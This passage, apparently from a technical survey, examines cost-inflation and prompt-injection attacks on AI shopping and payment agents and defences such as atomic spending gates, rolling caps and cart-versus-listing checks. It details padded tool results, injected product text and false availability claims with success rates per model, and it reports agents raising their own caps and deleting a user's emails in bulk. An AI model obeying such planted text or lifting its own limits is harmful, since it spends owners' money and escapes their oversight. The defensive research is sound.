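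OpenClaw puts the text of every enabled skill into every prompt. A malicious skill with very long instructions therefore raises the cost of every prompt, even when the agent doesn't use the skill.

### What a malicious tool cost in tests

The padded results in Zhang and colleagues' attacks also gave the agent a reason to call the malicious tool again. In the main experiment, they ran 243 sessions on six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral-Large and Llama-3.3-70B. They compared six versions of the attack, and the table covers the sessions for which they had a list price.

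| What the malicious tool did | Priced sessions | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (harmless sessions) | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |
| Returned padding and asked for another call | 16 | $1.293 | $3.404 |
| Changed the format and size of the padding | 14 | $1.074 | $2.994 |
| Sent the agent back and forth between tools | 3 | $0.359 | $1.066 |
| Started small and added more padding later | 19 | $0.582 | $0.715 |
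| Asked the model for long answers | 3 | $0.062 | $0.808 |
| Adjusted the padding to stay below a suspected limit | 14 | $0.083 | $1.368 |

Fifty-one of the 69 attacked sessions cost more than $0.10, which is four times the cost of the most expensive harmless session. The attack that returned padding every time had the highest median cost, but it failed on Llama-3.3-70B, where all nine of its sessions ended within two turns. On that model, the version of the attack that started small used far more tokens.

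The paper's amplification figure of 14,293 times is easy to misread because it compares all the input in a session with the input of the first call, and the sessions began with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens. By the same measure, harmless sessions have median amplifications of up to 55 times, depending on the model. Comparing the medians for attacked and harmless sessions on the same model is more informative. For the blunt attack, the attacked median is about 183 times the harmless one on Mistral-Large, 3 times on GPT-4o-mini and slightly below 1 times on Llama-3.3-70B.

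Much of the damage seems to come from making the agent work for longer. In a separate test where every session had four turns and four tool calls, attacked sessions cost 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as harmless ones. An owner who checked only the cost of each step might therefore see nothing unusual.

### Limits on calls and depth

The obvious defence against endless work is to limit how many calls the agent may make and how many rounds of links it may follow. The agent needs both limits, because even if it may follow only two rounds, it can still open 421 pages when each fake page has 20 links.

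A strict limit also stops legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that ended a run after five consecutive turns with tool calls. It interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks in their test, each of which needed 8 to 12 steps. They then changed the rule so that it also depended on how fast the retained text was growing. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 tasks, and together with the other limits it still stopped all 41 attacks replayed from recordings.

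Recorded attacks can't adapt to the defence, so the researchers also built seven attacks designed to get around particular limits. One added 9,999 tokens to the prompt each turn, because the software treated growth of more than 10,000 as suspicious. A limit on total prompt size caught it on the third turn. None of the seven cost more than $0.105 before the software stopped it.

A budget for the whole session is simpler, but it can also stop legitimate tasks. With a fixed budget of $0.10, an agent on Mistral Small 4 completed 13 of 24 legitimate tasks. It completed 22 when the software raised the budget to $0.13 and then $0.16 after verifying that the agent had reached certain milestones. The average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113.

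The researchers did not test a fixed budget of $0.16, which might have worked just as well on harmless tasks, so this comparison doesn't show that checking for progress caused the improvement. The checks should matter more during an attack, when they would deny extra money to an agent that is making no progress.

With the fixed budget, the agent also completed 9 of 12 tasks when the same task had already run under the other policy, compared with 4 of 12 when the fixed-budget run came first. Caching may explain the difference. If so, the same ten cents can buy different amounts of work, which makes it hard to set a tight budget that doesn't interrupt legitimate tasks.

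A limit does little to contain a repair loop if every retry brings a new budget. *Bounded Autonomy* proposes a system that gives each part of a task its token budget only once. If the agent runs out or gets stuck, it can draw on a recovery budget that all parts of the task share and the software never refills. The software also sets aside the maximum cost of each model call before sending it, so one long answer can't exceed the budget.

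The system relies on software outside the model to check that each part is finished, for example by looking up an order in the shop's database. This is feasible for buying shoes but harder for open-ended research, where no database records whether the agent has read enough.

Developers can also limit the length of each answer. In *SkillBloat*, this reduced the increase in token use but sometimes disrupted the task. A length limit doesn't cap the number of calls, so it can't contain a loop of short, cheap steps like those that caused some of the accidental overruns Khan collected.

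Limits like these may be rare. Zhang and colleagues searched the code of 3,830 public projects that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and found signs of any such limit in 71 of them. But most of these limits belong in the software that runs the agent, because that software has access to the whole session. The search therefore does not measure how many agents run without them.

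### Shortening or dropping old outputs

The agent's software can also reduce repeated billing by removing old tool outputs from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on 12 tasks with two providers: keeping every output in full, deleting old ones, and replacing old ones with short summaries of the facts. The software wrote these summaries by fixed rules, so they needed no extra calls to the model.

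When the agent did not need the old outputs, keeping them made a session 21 to 36 percent more expensive than deleting or summarising them. The typical difference was only about a hundredth of a cent, because the sessions were short and the models were cheap.

When later steps did depend on earlier outputs, deleting those outputs cut the agent's completions to 2 of 12 tasks with each provider. With summaries, it completed 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other, about as many as with the full outputs. Summaries are the better choice if the software can identify which facts matter. That was relatively easy in these tests because each step produced a distinct record that the task needed, whereas a page of shoe reviews has no such record.

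Removing old text can also make other attacks easier. If the software has dropped earlier receipts and the original listing from the prompt, the agent can't use them to detect a repeat charge or an inflated quote.

The owner's instructions can disappear in the same way. Dong and colleagues cite a case in which an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails in bulk after its software shortened the conversation and lost an instruction to ask for confirmation. They suggest that a malicious skill could cause this deliberately by filling the prompt until the software removes the owner's restrictions, then starting the expensive procedure. They did not test this attack, but a spending limit kept only in the prompt would be vulnerable to it. To protect the limit, the software would have to exempt the owner's instructions from shortening or store the limit outside the prompt.

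## Spending limits enforced outside the model

Shortening the prompt or planting text for the model to read doesn't change a hard limit. The limit can still fail if the payment gate miscounts money while several payments are under way, or if some payments bypass the gate.

### The gate's rule and why it works

The gate keeps track of three amounts:

- *B* is the cap.
- *S* is settled spending, the money that has already left the owner's account.
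- *R* is reserved spending, the money set aside for payments that the gate has approved but that have not settled yet.

Suppose the agent requests a payment that will cost at most *c*. The gate approves it only if

*S* + *R* + *c* ≤ *B*

and adds *c* to *R* in the same atomic step, which means that the gate can't start on another request between the check and the addition. When the payment settles, the gate subtracts *c* from *R* and adds the real charge to *S*. If the payment fails for good, the gate subtracts *c* from *R* and leaves *S* alone.

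For example, the shoe-buying agent has a cap of $100, has spent $80, and requests up to $15 for socks. The sum is 80 + 0 + 15 = 95, so the gate approves the payment and *R* becomes $15. The shop then charges $14, so *R* falls to zero, *S* rises to $94, and the agent has $6 left.

Under this rule, *S* + *R* can never exceed *B*. The total starts at zero, and only three kinds of event change it:

- An approval adds *c*, but the gate approves a payment only if the new total is at most *B*.
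- A settlement removes *c* and adds the real charge. The real charge is at most *c*, so the total stays the same or falls.
- A failed payment removes *c*, so the total falls.

None of these events can push the total above *B*, regardless of how many payments there are or the order in which they settle. Since *R* is never negative, settled spending can't exceed *B* either. This argument doesn't depend on why the model requests a payment, so it holds even if an attacker has completely deceived the agent, although the agent can still waste money within the cap.

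The proof depends on four conditions:

1. The amount *c* is at least as high as the real charge.
2. The check and the reservation form a single atomic step.
3. Every payment route goes through the gate.
4. The agent can't change *B*.

### Reserving less than the real charge

For a fixed price, *c* is easy to find. An x402 payment carries a signature for either an exact amount or a maximum, and the gate can reserve that amount. Charges for running a model are harder to predict, because nobody knows in advance how long the model's answer will be.

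#### Tools that count afterwards

Some budget tools avoid this difficulty by adding up costs only after each call, which under the rule amounts to reserving *c* = 0 for every payment. As a result, they can refuse calls only after one has already exceeded the cap.

Khan tested five common set-ups on a retry loop with a two-cent cap, running each 30 times, and every run exceeded the cap. Three of the set-ups limited steps or turns, not money. The other two, LiteLLM (a proxy between agents and model providers) and a cost-tracking add-on for LangGraph, counted money only after each call. Khan's own software, which reserves money before each call, never exceeded the cap. The 30 runs of each set-up were nearly identical by design, so they show how the mechanism behaves but give little evidence of how often it matters. In a separate test of 160 runs that varied more, his software again stayed within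 the cap.

If an agent makes one call at a time, a tool that counts spending only after each call lets it overspend by at most the cost of one call. The overspend can be much larger if the agent makes calls in parallel. With $1 left in the budget, an agent that starts 20 calls of $0.50 at once will spend $10 before the tool can refuse any of them.

Khan's 63 confirmed overruns come from 21 software projects, and he found none that was stopped before a user had paid for it. The largest loss for a single user was about $2,150. Developers often fixed the faults within days, but only after someone had reported the bill.

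#### Forecasts and three attacks on them

A gate can also predict what a call will cost. *Green SARC* describes a gate that learns from past calls and approves a new call if the predicted cost plus a safety margin fits the remaining budget. The margin is set so that the real cost exceeds this total in only a small share of calls, such as 5 percent. On records of real chatbot conversations, a margin based on a bell curve covered the real cost in 92 percent of cases instead of the intended 95 percent. A margin taken directly from past forecasting errors covered it in about 95 percent.

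Both methods rely on future costs resembling past ones, which an attacker can prevent. The paper simulates three attacks by someone who writes the prompt and knows how the estimator works, and the gate approves every request in all three.

| What the attack does | Real cost compared with the approved maximum | Requests that exceeded the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the answer much longer than the forecast | 3.8 times | 100% |
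| Names a cheap model while an expensive one does the work | 5.0 times | 100% |
| Pads each request to just below the size limit | 0.95 times | 5% |

The padding attack uses up the budget faster but keeps spending within the cap, while the other two attacks invalidate the proof, so spending can exceed the cap. Suppose the shoe agent has spent $80 of its $100 budget and the gate reserves $15 for a request that actually costs 3.8 times as much. The charge is $57, which brings total spending to $137.

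*Green SARC* relies on a later audit to catch such requests, so the owner pays for at least one of them. A gate could prevent both attacks by reserving the highest possible cost instead of the likely cost. To do this, it would have to limit the length of the answer and use the price of the model that the software actually calls, even if the request specifies something else.

#### What a safe reservation costs

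In outline, Khan's software estimates the size of the prompt from its length in bytes, adds the maximum length of the answer, and multiplies by the list price. For Anthropic's models, it doubles the prompt estimate because in testing the actual size was up to 1.88 times the estimate.

The result is a bound only if the provider respects the maximum length. Khan warns that this fails for reasoning models, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the maximum does not cover. For those models, he recommends relying mainly on the provider's own limits on reasoning. The bound also fails if the provider raises its prices during a session or reports less usage than it bills for.

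A high reservation also blocks work that the owner could have afforded. Khan's default method reserved an average of 6.2 times the real cost, with a median of 2.5 times. A version that adjusts to past calls lowered the median to 2.1 times. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the reservation within about 10 percent of the real cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

In a trial with 40 tasks and a cap of $0.05, the software completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent $0.0404. The remaining $0.0096, almost a fifth of the budget, was less than the roughly $0.0104 that the software reserved for a task. That reserve was 5.64 times the average task's cost of about $0.0018.

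### Simultaneous payments

An agent often divides a job among sub-agents that work at the same time. Suppose the cap is $100, settled spending is $80, and two sub-agents each request $15. A naive gate checks each request against the cap by counting only settled spending, so it approves both, and the total can reach $110.

1. The gate checks one request, finds that 80 + 15 = 95, and approves it.
2. Before that payment settles, the gate checks the other request. Settled spending is still $80, so it approves this one too.
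3. Both payments settle, and total spending reaches $110.

With a reservation, the later check would have been 80 + 15 + 15 = 110, and the gate would have refused. But reserving doesn't help if another check can run after the gate reads the totals and before it writes the reservation. Two copies of the gate could both read *R* = 0 and both approve. The software needs a lock, or a database that performs the check and the update as one operation.

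Khan reproduced this race with three sub-agents that called a model at the same time under a shared cap of 0.060 cents. Each call cost 0.023 cents. Without a lock, all three passed the check before any had recorded its spending, and the total came to 0.069 cents in each of the 30 runs.

With a lock and a reservation of 0.031 cents per call, spending never exceeded the cap. Only one call went ahead, because two reservations would have totalled 0.062 cents, which is over the cap. The software refused the other two calls. If it had made them wait for the first to settle, a second call would have fitted, since the first call's actual cost of 0.023 cents plus a new reservation of 0.031 cents comes to 0.054 cents. A gate that queues requests can therefore complete more work under the same cap than one that rejects them immediately.

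Khan's software prevents the mistake earlier, when the program is compiled. He wrote it in Rust, a programming language that can forbid copying a value, so a program in which two sub-agents share one unprotected budget doesn't compile. An ordinary counter with a correct lock controls spending just as well, but a programmer can forget the lock. This does happen: 11 of the 110 entries in Khan's full catalogue (the 63 confirmed overruns plus 47 feature requests and known gaps) involve delegation to sub-agents. None of the 21 projects uses Rust, so most developers would have to rely on locks.

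A lock inside one program doesn't protect a budget that several servers share. *Green SARC* includes an experimental version that keeps the totals in a shared database. It also releases a crashed server's reservations after a while so that the money doesn't stay blocked. Releasing a reservation is safe only if the payment can no longer go through. A signed x402 payment has an expiry time, so a gate should hold the reservation at least until then.

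### Payments that bypass the gate

The fake documentation site that Zscaler found accepted its $3 fee by card or in ether. If the owner's gate controls only the cryptocurrency wallet and the agent's browser has a stored card, the agent can pay by card without going through the gate. Later subscription charges can also bypass the gate, because the seller starts them without a new request from the agent. Charges for using the model bypass it too.

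*Green SARC* traces this requirement to the reference monitor, an idea from a 1972 security study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a check that runs on every access, that nobody can tamper with, and that is small enough to verify. For payments, the simplest way to approximate a reference monitor is to give the gate the only copy of the card details or signing key, so that the agent can't pay without going through the gate.

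*Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) describes a gate that replaces the standard Python program for making x402 payments. It removes personal data from the payment request, applies the spending limits, checks for duplicate payments, and logs each decision. It protects only payments that go through it, so an agent that can still use the standard program with the same key can bypass it. Stantchev's experiments test the removal of personal data and give no evidence about the spending limits.

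A limit at the provider is harder to bypass, because the provider itself refuses the charge. But the limit covers only that provider's charges. Khan notes that a budget at Amazon's cloud service can't cap spending across several model providers. An owner with a $100 limit at each of three providers has a total limit of $300.

The agent must also be unable to change the cap. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found in *I-HITL* that agents raised their own caps when they had access to the approval channel.

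### Choosing what to cap

The rule works for any *B*, but the owner has to decide which payments count towards it.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | The size of a single loss | Any number of smaller payments |
| Per task | The total for one job | A fresh budget for every new task |
| Per payee | What one seller can collect | Payments to other sellers, or to the same one under another name |
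| Per period | How fast money can leave | The same loss again in the next period |
| Prepaid balance | Everything until the owner adds money | Loss of the whole balance at once |
| Share for each sub-agent | The spending of each sub-agent | Unused money that other sub-agents can't spend |

Splitting a payment into smaller ones can get around a cap on each payment. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in a simulated stock market. A limit on single orders rejected an order for 60 units but accepted six orders for 10 units at the same price, and a cap on the total prevented this.

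A per-task spending cap is useful if the owner starts every task, but much weaker if outside content can start one. For example, if an agent opens a new task for each invoice it receives by email, an attacker who sends 50 invoices gets 50 separate budgets.

A cap per payee is less effective when one seller can easily pose as several. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) tested how agents choose among paid services in a directory. Five fake servers run by one attacker attracted 60.2 percent of the agents' choices. With a cap of $20 per payee, those five servers could collect $100. Stantchev's gate sets this cap per web host, and one seller can easily run several hosts.

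#### Daily and monthly caps

A cap of $100 per calendar day lets an agent spend $200 in a few minutes, $100 at 23:59 and $100 at 00:01, because the count resets at midnight. A gate that also clears its reservations at midnight makes this worse, because approved payments that have not settled no longer count toward the cap.

A rolling cap, such as Stantchev's daily limit, avoids the problem by counting every payment from the past 24 hours. The gate should count a payment as reserved until it settles, and start its 24 hours at that point. This ensures that no 24-hour period contains more than $100 of settled payments.

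Neither kind of daily cap limits the total loss from an attack that nobody notices. If an attack takes $100 a day for 30 days, the owner loses $3,000 while the agent stays within its cap every day. An owner who checks the account once a week would lose about $700 before noticing. A separate monthly cap of $500 would limit the loss to $500 a month, even if nobody checked. Some wallets allow several caps at once. Circle's wallets for agents, for example, have limits per transaction, day, week and month, as Breckenridge and colleagues describe. A gate with several caps has to check them all and reserve the amount under each in a single atomic step.

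#### Prepaid balances and divided budgets

A prepaid balance still limits spending if the gate has a fault, because the payment system itself rejects any payment larger than the remaining balance. In the race between two $15 payments, a wallet with $20 left could cover only one. But a legitimate task can also run out of money halfway.

An owner can also divide the budget among the sub-agents in advance. They then don't need a shared counter while they work, so they can't race each other. Khan tested this with the cap of 0.060 cents, which gave each of three sub-agents 0.020 cents. Each call had to reserve 0.031 cents, so the software refused all three and the agents did nothing. With a cap of 0.100 cents, each share was about 0.033 cents and all three calls went through. But if five sub-agents split $100 equally, none of them can buy a $60 pair of shoes, even if the other four need nothing.

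### What limits cost in legitimate work

A hard limit also prevents some legitimate work, and several experiments have measured how much.

*Green SARC* tested its gate on 400 simulated planning jobs that together needed about 3.07 million tokens. With a budget of 1.5 million tokens, or 49 percent of what the jobs needed, 49 percent of the jobs finished and the gate approved no step that would have exceeded the budget. The share of jobs that finish can also be much smaller than the share of tokens budgeted. On a record of 50,000 real requests to OpenAI models, with a budget of half the usual tokens, the gate approved 36 percent of the steps and only 14 percent of the jobs finished.

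The study also tried a softer method, which set a price on spending and let the agent act whenever an action seemed worth it. The researcher set this price so that average spending would match the budget, but spending still exceeded the budget in 91.5 percent of simulated runs. The gate never exceeded the budget and still used 99.9 percent of it, which is a stronger argument for a gate than the absence of overspending alone.

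#### Refusing, revising and escalating

In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that can approve an action, revise it, block it or escalate it to a person or another trusted process, so a refusal doesn't have to end the task. Their agents were sellers that negotiated with simulated buyers, and the models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.5. They created 50 hostile buyer profiles, including one who invents a personal crisis to get a lower price and another who plants instructions to obtain a refund.

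The gate reduced the share of negotiations in which the seller took at least one unsafe action from 88 percent to zero, and raised the share that reached a valid agreement from 12 percent to 96 percent. It often did this by correcting the price. If a seller with a minimum of $90 offered to accept $85, the gate changed the offer to $90 and the negotiation continued. According to Shi and colleagues, neither blocking alone nor instructions in the prompt produced the same improvement.

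The fall to zero is partly true by definition, because the gate enforced the kind of rule the researchers used to identify unsafe actions. The rise in valid agreements is more informative, but it may not apply to an agent that buys things. A seller's gate can raise its own offer, but a buyer's gate can't make a shop accept $100 for a pair that costs $110. It can only send the agent back to look for a cheaper pair.

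#### Which rule causes the refusals

Nandi and colleagues measured lost work directly by running agents on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in their simulated stock market. In one task, the agent had to offer to buy and sell the same share. With all the gates on, the amount Sonnet both bought and sold fell by about 15 percent.

Only 9 of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders broke the cap on the total size of open orders, the rule most like a spending cap. Another 63 broke a rule against spreading orders over too many prices, and 16 would have traded against the agent's own orders. An owner who raised the cap to reduce rejections would have let few of these orders through.

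In a simpler task, the agent had to buy 40 units at a low cost. Haiku completed about 60 percent of the order, and the cap on the total lowered this by 5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 10). This task is closer to what a shopping agent does, so it may better show how much a spending cap reduces what an agent gets done, but the result comes from a simulated market with no attacker.

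The same study compares an instruction with an enforced rule. Without restrictions, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about proper conduct reduced this to 2 sessions, and the gates reduced it to zero. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, and adding it reduced the amount Haiku bought and sold by 2.8 units per session, with no detectable benefit. An instruction can therefore cause lost work too, but it leaves no list of refused orders to show where the loss came from.

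### Settlement flaws in x402

The gate relies on the payment system's report of whether a payment has settled. On x402 this report can be wrong, because a web server responds within moments while a blockchain takes longer to finalize a transfer. Researchers have found several flaws caused by this difference in timing or by how servers handle payments, and most of them harm the seller.

| Flaw | What happens | Who loses |
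|---|---|---|
| Pre-empted settlement | An outsider submits the buyer's signed payment first, and the seller's server treats it as failed | Payer |
| Manipulated directory | The agent chooses an attacker's paid service | Payer |
| Delivery before settlement | The seller delivers, and the payment then fails | Seller |
| Reused payment | One payment obtains several deliveries | Seller |
| Swapped purchase | A payment for one item obtains another at the same price | Seller |
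| Leaking cache | A web cache gives paid content to people who haven't paid | Seller |
| Overdrawn allowance | The buyer's allowance doesn't cover the work that the seller has done | Seller |
| Hidden computing | The buyer makes a model do far more unseen work than the price covers | Seller |

#### Flaws that harm the payer

Li and colleagues demonstrated pre-empted settlement on a test blockchain. One of x402's payment methods lets anyone who sees a signed payment submit it. If an outsider submits it before the seller's payment service does, the payment goes through but the service's attempt fails. The server then refuses access and asks for payment again.

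This can also break the gate's proof. Suppose the agent has spent $80 of its $100 limit and pays $15 more. An outsider pre-empts the payment, the server reports a failure, and the gate releases the $15 it had reserved. When the agent tries again, the gate calculates 80 + 0 + 15 = 95 and approves another payment. Total spending is now $110, the same as in the race between two sub-agents. To prevent this, the gate has to look up the payment on the blockchain before it releases a reservation, because the money may have left the wallet even though the server reported a failure.

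Attackers who manipulate a directory exploit a flaw in how agents find sellers, and the payment still settles as intended. In one test by Li and colleagues, agents chose a single server with a carefully written description 71.8 percent of the time. A spending cap limits the resulting loss but does not prevent the manipulation.

Stantchev also lists the risk that someone could intercept a signed payment and use it to charge the payer's wallet twice. This seems unlikely with the usual method for USDC. Ling and colleagues explain that each signature contains a one-time number, which the currency's own program on the blockchain accepts only once. This check doesn't prevent repeat charges when the agent signs a new payment for each one.

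#### Flaws that harm the seller

In the flaws that Ling and colleagues found, the attacker is the buyer. The signature on a payment covers the seller, the amount, the one-time number and the expiry time, but not the item. A buyer can therefore sign a payment for one item and attach it to a request for another at the same price, unless the seller's software separately checks that the payment was for the requested item.

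Payment reuse exploits a race much like the one at the gate. Several requests arrive with the same signed payment, and the server approves them all before it records the payment as used. On a live service, Li and colleagues obtained 248 deliveries for one payment. As with the gate, the fix is to make the server check the payment and mark it as used in a single atomic step.

Sellers can also protect themselves by delivering only after a payment is final on the blockchain. This moves the risk to the buyer, who has made an irreversible payment and must trust the seller to deliver.

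## Checking what each payment is for

A hard limit of $100 doesn't stop the shoe-buying agent from paying $100 for a pair of laces. To prevent waste within that limit, software outside the model also has to check what the agent is buying, who gets the money and what the price should be.

### When an attacker uses the budget first

A spending cap can make an attack more harmful, because money that goes to the attacker is no longer available for the owner's purchase. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes an email agent that loses its allowance of one message per run in the same way. In the Budget Race example, the agent reads the attacker's email before sending the owner's reply, and a planted instruction makes it send out a private reset code instead. In Budget First, the agent sends the owner's reply before reading the email, so the allowance is already used up when the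 planted instruction arrives, and the software blocks the attacker's message.

A computer-checked proof shows that Budget First withstands every attack that plants instructions for the agent to send a message. The proof concerns leaks of private data, but the order in which an agent reads and pays also affects how much money an attacker can take. Suppose the shoe agent has $100, and its owner wants the same $60 pair as last year and perhaps some socks. If the agent reads sock reviews first and a false review persuades it to spend $50, the gate later blocks the shoe purchase because only $50 is left. If the agent pays for the shoes first, the attacker can get at most $40.

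This order is impossible when the agent has to read listings to decide what to buy, but the gate can still set money aside beforehand. For example, it could reserve $60 of a $100 budget for one shop before the agent reads anything, and release that money only to that shop. The remaining $40 would still be exposed.

Approvals can fail like budgets. In another of the formal examples, a user approves the email agent's next message without fixing its content, and a planted instruction makes the agent send private data under that approval. If the user approves the exact message, the agent can send only that message. The proof assumes that the model does not keep obeying planted instructions forever. Likewise, an approval for "one payment of up to $60" lets an attacker choose the payee, but an approval to pay a named shop $60 for a particular pair of shoes does not. Planted text might still trigger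 that exact payment early, but the owner would get the shoes.

### One dishonest charge and five checks

Suppose a shop lists a pair of shoes at $40 but quotes the agent $48. The agent pays, but the shop claims the payment failed and asks for another $48. If the agent pays again, it has spent $96, which is within the hard limit, and the owner has lost $56. If a check catches the inflated price, the shop can charge the listed $40 and still ask for payment twice. The table shows how five checks, each used alone, would handle both versions.

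| Check | Two charges of $48 | Two charges of $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the quote with the listed price | Refuses both | Allows both, owner loses $40 |
| Search receipts for the same item | Allows one, owner loses $8 | Allows one, owner loses nothing |
| Payee allowlist that includes the shop | Allows both, owner loses $56 | Allows both, owner loses $40 |
| Approval for one pair from this shop at $40 | Refuses both | Allows one, owner loses nothing |
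| Check of the transaction's effects, with the shop as an approved payee | Allows both, owner loses $56 | Allows both, owner loses $40 |

To compare a quote with the listed price, the software has to save the price when the agent opens the listing, because the seller can change it later. It also has to treat tax and shipping as separate items, or it will refuse honest totals. The models in Agent Money Benchmark had both numbers and still paid some inflated quotes, so the gate should make the comparison on every payment. The comparison can't show whether the listed price was fair, so it won't catch a seller who slowly raises that price.

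A receipt search needs a rule for what counts as the same purchase. A seller can evade a search for the same product number by giving the product a new one, while a search for the same payee and amount will also stop a genuine order for a second pair. When a seller claims that a payment failed, the gate can check with the card company or on the blockchain instead of relying on the seller.

An allowlist is a fixed list of payees that may receive money. It blocks payments to an attacker's own account, but it can't detect a dishonest charge from a shop on the list. It also prevents the agent from using a cheaper shop that nobody has added. Aviv and colleagues point out that AP2 can record a marketplace as the merchant and leave the actual seller unnamed, so an allowlist that includes a marketplace may in effect include every seller there.

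An approval for an exact item, payee and price handles both versions of the charge if the agent can use it only once. But someone has to choose the item first, and an attacker can influence that choice.

The last check examines what a transaction would do to the owner's wallet. It is the strictest in most respects, since it can also catch hidden transfers and permissions to withdraw more money later. But the version described below accepts payments to approved payees, up to a maximum, without checking what they are for, so it would let both charges through.

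### Why a valid AP2 signature can cover a manipulated choice

AP2's signatures protect the terms of a sale but not the agent's choice of what to buy. If a false statement in a listing leads the agent to pick a $95 pair over a $60 one, the merchant signs an accurate cart for the $95 pair, the amounts match, and every signature is valid.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports that AP2's security document calls preventing prompt injection infeasible and relies on constraints in the mandates, such as a maximum amount, to limit the damage. These constraints help only if somebody fills them in. One of AP2's two sample shopping agents, intended for purchases with the user present, leaves them empty, and the accompanying software finds no violations in an empty list. The other, for purchases with the user absent, sets a price range and a list of allowed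 payees.

Louck and colleagues attacked the first sample agent through the text of product descriptions, extending the earlier attacks by Debi and colleagues. They tried three approaches:

- An instruction to look up another customer's stored payment methods worked in 90 percent of 50 trials.
- An instruction to alter the cart, for example by adding an item or raising a price, worked in 56 percent of 50 trials.
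- A false claim that the cheaper product was no longer available and that a more expensive one had replaced it worked in 73.3 percent of 90 trials.

These rates aren't directly comparable because the first two come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the third from its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the older model, the false claim worked only 23.3 percent of the time. The researchers had also improved the wording of the two instructions over three rounds, which raised their success rates from 32 to 90 percent and from 14 to 56 percent. The results show what a persistent attacker can achieve against a small model, and an average dishonest listing would probably do worse.

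The false claim is the most relevant attack for a budget, and it also worked on larger models. Its success rate ranged from 23.3 to 73.3 percent across 17 Google models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.1 percent. GPT-5.5 followed the claim 41.1 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so only 1.2 percent of the time, because it usually checked availability with the merchant, suggested a third product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand.

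How the text reached the model also mattered. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched the same text from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never did so in 12 trials with a version of the page without the claim.

### Comparing the cart with the listing

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which checks the transaction that results from the merchant's text and mostly ignores the text's wording. For stored payment methods, it gives the agent a single-use token tied to the current session, so the agent can't name another customer's account.

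For the cart, A-VIP records the identifier, price and currency of each product when the merchant displays it. It accepts a signed cart only if every line matches that record, the quantity is no higher than the user requested, and the total equals the sum of the lines. The payee must be the merchant that displayed the product, and one approval can't produce two signed carts. In the shoe example, A-VIP would refuse both the $48 price and the second charge. A cart can include tax, shipping and discounts as separate lines if the merchant displayed them or the user authorised them.

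The cart checks caught all seven kinds of altered cart in the tests and refused no legitimate ones. However, they accepted all 68 carts that resulted from a successful false claim about availability, because each contained a real product at its displayed price.

In another test, the researchers collected purchases that 27 models had made after reading false statements. They then checked which rules, including the constraints AP2 already offers, would have stopped those purchases.

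| Effect of the false statement | Cases | Rule that stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The payment went to the attacker | 634 | List of allowed payees |
| The price rose from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | Maximum set at the requested price |
| The cart contained an extra item at the same total | 597 | Comparison with the displayed listing |
| The agent chose a more expensive product | 567 | Maximum amount, but only if it was tight |

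AP2's own constraints would therefore have prevented many of these attacks if the sample agent had used them. Attacks that steer the agent to a more expensive product within the budget are harder to stop. To catch these, A-VIP compares the agent's choice with the cheapest product that meets the user's requirements and asks the user to confirm any extra spending.

This rule flagged all 68 carts that the other checks had accepted. It also required confirmation for all 16 legitimate requests in which the user wanted a premium product but gave no budget. It required none for eight similar requests with a budget, because a stated budget counts as permission to spend up to that amount.

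Louck and colleagues argue that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without weakening the protection. That seems true only for products that cost more than the budget. Under the rule they describe, an owner who allows $100 would get no warning when the agent buys the $95 pair instead of the $60 one. The owner could set both a budget and a limit on how much more the agent may pay than the price of the cheapest suitable product.

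A-VIP needs only about 20 milliseconds of computing per purchase and no extra model call. But the same team designed the attacks, the legitimate purchases and the defence, and real shops may display their fees less neatly than the test merchants did.

### When the owner approves the wrong limit

Constraints in a mandate protect the owner only if they match what the owner asked for. Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to AP2 v0.2, ten of which make AP2 accept or act on a mandate that differs from what the user intended. They rated eight of the 48 high risk in at least one type of deployment and built five demonstrations that cover all eight.

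In the first demonstration, a user wants an agent to buy a camera for at most $50 while the user is away. The attack has five steps.

1. A sub-agent is supposed to raise an alarm if the proposed mandate exceeds the request. A change to its prompt has made it accept exceptions that the context appears to justify.
2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will become known at checkout.
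3. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The shopping agent copies this into the mandate, which now has a maximum of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money.
4. The sub-agent raises no alarm. The approval screen describes the extra $30 as room for checkout costs, and the user approves.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

The user did sign an $80 limit, so every later check passes, and a payment gate would enforce that limit correctly. The proof that a gate keeps spending within its limit assumes that the agent can't change the limit, but here the agent proposed the limit and the user accepted it.

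Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen reject any maximum above the user's original limit. They would let a merchant's text report a fee, but not justify a higher maximum or remove a restriction. The screen should also show the exact maximum and clearly state if the mandate allows payment to anyone.

The attack requires several failures at once, and the researchers demonstrated it on a system they had built. They didn't measure how many users would approve the $80. Their risk ratings are fairly consistent, since eight independent experts reached the same severity level in 111 of 120 ratings. This agreement doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed.

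Automatic testing may also miss the problem. The researchers' scanner found between 50 and 100 percent of the threats in four test systems. In the system with several sub-agents, it missed the manipulation of the agent's context in all five runs. The camera attack depends on the same kind of manipulation.

### Checking a transaction's effects before signing

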